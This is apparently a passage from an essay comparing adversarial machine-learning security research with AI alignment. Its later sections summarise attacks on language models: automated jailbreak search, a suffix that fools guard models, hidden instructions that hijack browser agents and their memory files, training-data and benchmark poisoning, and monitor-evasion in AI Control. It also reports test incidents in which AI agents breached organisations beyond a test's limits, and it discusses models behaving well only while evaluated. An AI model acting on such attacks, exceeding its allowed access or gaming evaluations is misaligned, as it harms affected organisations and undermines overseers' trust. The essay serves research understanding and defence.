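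Adversarial examples can also reveal how models differ from people. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that a model can outperform people on ordinary inputs but do no better than random guessing on altered ones. Accuracy on ordinary test images is therefore a poor predictor of how a model will behave on inputs chosen to mislead it.

### Why not just knock the sign over?

Gilmer and colleagues, most of them at Google, doubted that much of this research had to do with real security. They mainly criticised papers on defences, more than fifty of which assumed that the attacker was given an ordinary image and could change it only slightly. They looked for a real product where an attacker would have to make an undetectable change, but found no convincing example. A spammer can write a new message from scratch, and someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture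 because viewers don't mind. The defences were often weak even under these artificial rules. Later tests had shown that 18 of them were less robust than their designers reported.

The road-sign attack was one of the main examples Gilmer and colleagues used. They accepted that its stickers were far from subtle, but argued that the attack takes much more expertise than putting a bag over the sign or knocking it over. Knocking the sign over works in any light and from any angle, and requires no knowledge of the car's model. Signs also fall over in the wind, so carmakers have to prepare for missing ones anyway. Gilmer and colleagues also warned that a computed attack might not transfer to a real product. Later tests on commercial cars, where 28 of the 30 combinations failed, support that warning.

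Their objection is weaker for attacks that change what a sign means. A car that misses a 35 mph sign may keep its speed, but the Tesla that read the sign as 85 mph began to accelerate. An attacker could cover the sign with a picture of an 85 mph sign, but human drivers would notice and someone would soon remove it. Stickers that look like graffiti might stay up for months. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that a less noticeable attack may last longer and be easier to deny.

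The Chicago tools come closer to the example that Gilmer and colleagues could not find. An artist cannot swap her painting for one that is easier to protect, and most artists want the altered version to look almost the same. About a third of those surveyed would accept an obvious change, however, so an invisible alteration is strongly preferred but not strictly required.

Gilmer and colleagues also pointed out that a defender has a large advantage if the attacker has to move first, because the defender can collect the attacker's examples and train a new model on them. Three years later, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues used this method to defeat Fawkes. Here the "attacker" was a person protecting her own face, and the "defender" was the company that had scraped her photos.

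People in industry also doubted the usual threat models. *Ares* (2022) cites a survey in which most organisations had heard of adversarial examples but lacked the tools to study them, and quotes a remark that the subject "looks futuristic". This may reflect poor preparation as much as low risk, but it suggests that the people who build products were not persuaded by research that assumed unrealistic attackers.

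### What counts as success against a language model?

In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fear that another decade of this research may produce no meaningful progress. They point out that the field has not solved even its simplest problem, making an image classifier withstand small changes to pixels. They also argue that language models have made the field's problems harder in three ways. Three of the four researchers had also worked on the attack that broke Glaze's protection.

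Researchers find it harder to define a successful attack on a chatbot than on an image classifier. In the image problem, an attacker may typically change each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255, and succeeds if the classifier gives the wrong label. An attack on a chatbot can use any text, and succeeds if the answer is "harmful", which has no exact definition. Some attackers can also retrain the chatbot, which would make no sense in the image problem because anyone who can retrain a classifier can make it useless.

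The strongest attack is also harder to find for text than for images. Pixel brightness can change gradually, so an attacker can follow the gradient, but words are discrete. Rando and colleagues report that people working by hand still found better attacks than automated methods did, so a defence that survives an automated test may fail against a clever person.

Evaluation is less reliable because researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Suppose this judge detects 80 of 100 harmful answers, and a developer builds a filter from the same model. The filter blocks those 80, and the judge classifies the other 20 as harmless, so the filter gets a perfect score despite letting 20 harmful answers through. Companies also change their models without announcing it, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test.

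Data poisoning has further difficulties. A language model is trained in several stages, and a later stage may overwrite the effect of poison from an earlier one. To measure the effect properly, researchers must train the same model with and without the poison, and a single training run of a leading model can cost millions of dollars.

Rando and colleagues also discuss several opposing views. One is that progress looks slow only because researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones. Another is that a chatbot's task is simpler than an image classifier's, since it only has to refuse certain requests in every context. They reply to the second view that an attacker can split a forbidden request into questions that each look harmless. They accept that newer models are generally harder to attack, but say that worst-case robustness, which matters more as models become more capable, has barely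 improved.

These criticisms affect the three groups differently. The commercial-car tests had a clear measure of success, because a car either displays the stop sign or does not. Glaze already had the problem that Rando and colleagues describe, because its success depended on artists' judgement of style.

Rando and colleagues see two good reasons for such research, to expose real vulnerabilities or to advance scientific understanding, and want each paper to make clear which purpose it serves. A demonstration on a real product can be valuable even if its measure of harm is rough, but research meant to advance understanding should use a problem narrow enough to measure properly. The stop-sign classifier experiments are better suited to advancing understanding, because the researchers trained the models and cropped the pictures themselves. The work on commercial cars fits the purpose of exposing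 real vulnerabilities.

### How security researchers argue about right and wrong

Computer security has its own literature on research ethics. The Menlo Report of 2012 adapted principles from medical research, such as respect for persons and avoiding harm, to studies of computer systems. In *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (2023), Kohno, Acar and Loh describe cases where these principles conflict.

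In one scenario, researchers find a flaw in a wireless medical implant that nobody can repair because its maker has gone out of business. By assumption, no one will ever exploit the flaw. If the researchers announce it, frightened patients may have the implant removed. If 1% of 10,000 patients did so, 100 people would lose the benefit of their treatment and nobody would be safer.

A consequentialist, who judges an action by its results, would therefore keep the flaw secret. A deontologist, who starts from duties and rights, might answer that patients have a right to know about a device in their own bodies. Kohno and colleagues do not say who is right. They want researchers, especially those on committees that select conference papers, to recognise when a disagreement comes from these different ways of reasoning. They also warn researchers not to pick whichever framework justifies what they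 already want to do, because sometimes the right decision is not to do the study.

The argument over Nightshade divides in a similar way, since critics emphasise the harm to a model's users and supporters emphasise the artist's rights. An AI company that finds a dangerous weakness in its model and has no complete fix faces a choice much like the one about the implant. These frameworks deal with what researchers may do, but alignment researchers also have to decide what goals an AI system should have, and rules for disclosing flaws cannot settle that.

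### From road signs to language models and agents

Several people who worked on the road-sign attack now study language models. According to InfoconDB's *Ivan Evtimov*, Evtimov led the technical side of red teaming (attacking a model before its release to find its weaknesses) for Meta's Llama 3. He also wrote with Dziemian and colleagues about hidden instructions that hijack agents, and his co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and the British and American government institutes that test AI. On such projects, security researchers already work with people from organisations concerned with AI safety.

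ML Anthology also lists Evtimov as a co-author, with Rando, Carlini and Tramèr, of *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2025). The study tested whether the effects of poisoning the first stage of training survive the later stages that make a model helpful and harmless. With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, the effects of three of the four attacks survived. This addresses a question that the study of 250 poisoned documents left open, though with a much larger share of poisoned data.

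Bo Li, who was at Berkeley when she worked on the road-sign paper, later helped lead *DecodingTrust* (2023), which tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for problems such as bias, privacy leaks and vulnerability to altered text. Chaowei Xiao, who was at Michigan at that time, later co-wrote *AutoDAN* (2023), which automatically searches for readable prompts that get a model to break its rules.

Prakash has moved in the same direction. He co-authored *PRP* (2024), an attack on systems in which a second model, called a guard, checks the main model's answers. The attack searches for a short piece of text that makes the guard accept any harmful answer that begins with it, then gets the main model to begin its answers that way. The text has to work with many answers, just as a sticker on a stop sign has to work from many angles.

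At Washington, Roesner and her colleagues study how AI agents can go wrong in real software. Browsers normally stop one website from reading a user's data on another. Roesner and David Kohlbrenner found that hidden instructions can bypass this protection if an AI agent operates the browser, and they demonstrated a complete attack on OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas. In other work, Roesner and colleagues planted instructions in the files where agents store memories between sessions, and those instructions could affect later sessions too.

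*Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, a paper from September 2026, comes closest to alignment. Roesner and Kohno examined coding agents that modify themselves and use a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, to measure whether they have improved. They showed that an attacker who poisons the benchmark can cause several research systems to become agents that tend to write insecure code, even on unrelated tasks. A human attacker starts the process, but the resulting agent acts against its users' interests without further instructions. The title refers to a 1984 lecture by Ken Thompson, who described a compiler that secretly adds a back door to the programs it translates.

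In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a security evaluation (METR, August 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, July 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). These were ordinary security incidents for the organisations affected, but for the developers they were also failures to keep their own systems within the limits of a test, so neither the security field nor the AI safety field can deal with such cases alone.

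### What each field could learn from the other

Alignment researchers could do more to plan for component failure, as security researchers habitually do. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, including Kohno (2020), argue that machine learning is less exceptional than its uncertain, hard-to-interpret behaviour makes it seem, because security researchers already deal with unpredictable faults in enormous programs. They applied four established security practices to learned models and found that they helped, though each needed more research.

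Tests of web agents show why this habit is useful. In the *WASP* benchmark, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) found that even strong agents very often began to follow simple malicious instructions written by people, but frequently weren't competent enough to finish what the attacker wanted. This is poor protection, since a more capable agent might finish the same task.

*ceLLMate* (2025) describes a stricter test, whose result doesn't depend on how easily an agent can be fooled. Its designers assumed that an attacker had taken over the agent completely, and wrote programs that carried out 12 of the attacker's goals from *WASP* on GitLab, a website for software projects. Rules enforced in the browser blocked all 12. The test covered only two legitimate tasks on one website, and rules would be much harder to write for an agent that needs broad permissions. But the same reasoning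 applies whether a stranger has hijacked the agent or the agent has a harmful goal of its own. Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues took a similar approach in *AI Control* (2023), testing whether safeguards would still work if a capable model deliberately tried to get around them.

Security researchers could in turn learn from alignment research how to test a system that may behave differently when tested. The sign classifier's answer depended only on the photograph, but an agent that recognises an evaluation might behave well only until the evaluation ends. A low failure rate would then be misleading, and researchers would need other evidence, such as the model's internal computations or its behaviour when it has no sign of being evaluated.

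The Chicago group's work raises a different question for alignment, about whose intentions count. An image generator that copies an illustrator's style on request does what its developer and user want. Making it follow their intentions more closely would not help the illustrator, who never agreed to take part. Zhao asks the people a system affects what they need. Doing the same could help alignment researchers notice such conflicts, but someone would still have to decide whether to put the illustrator's interests or the user's first.
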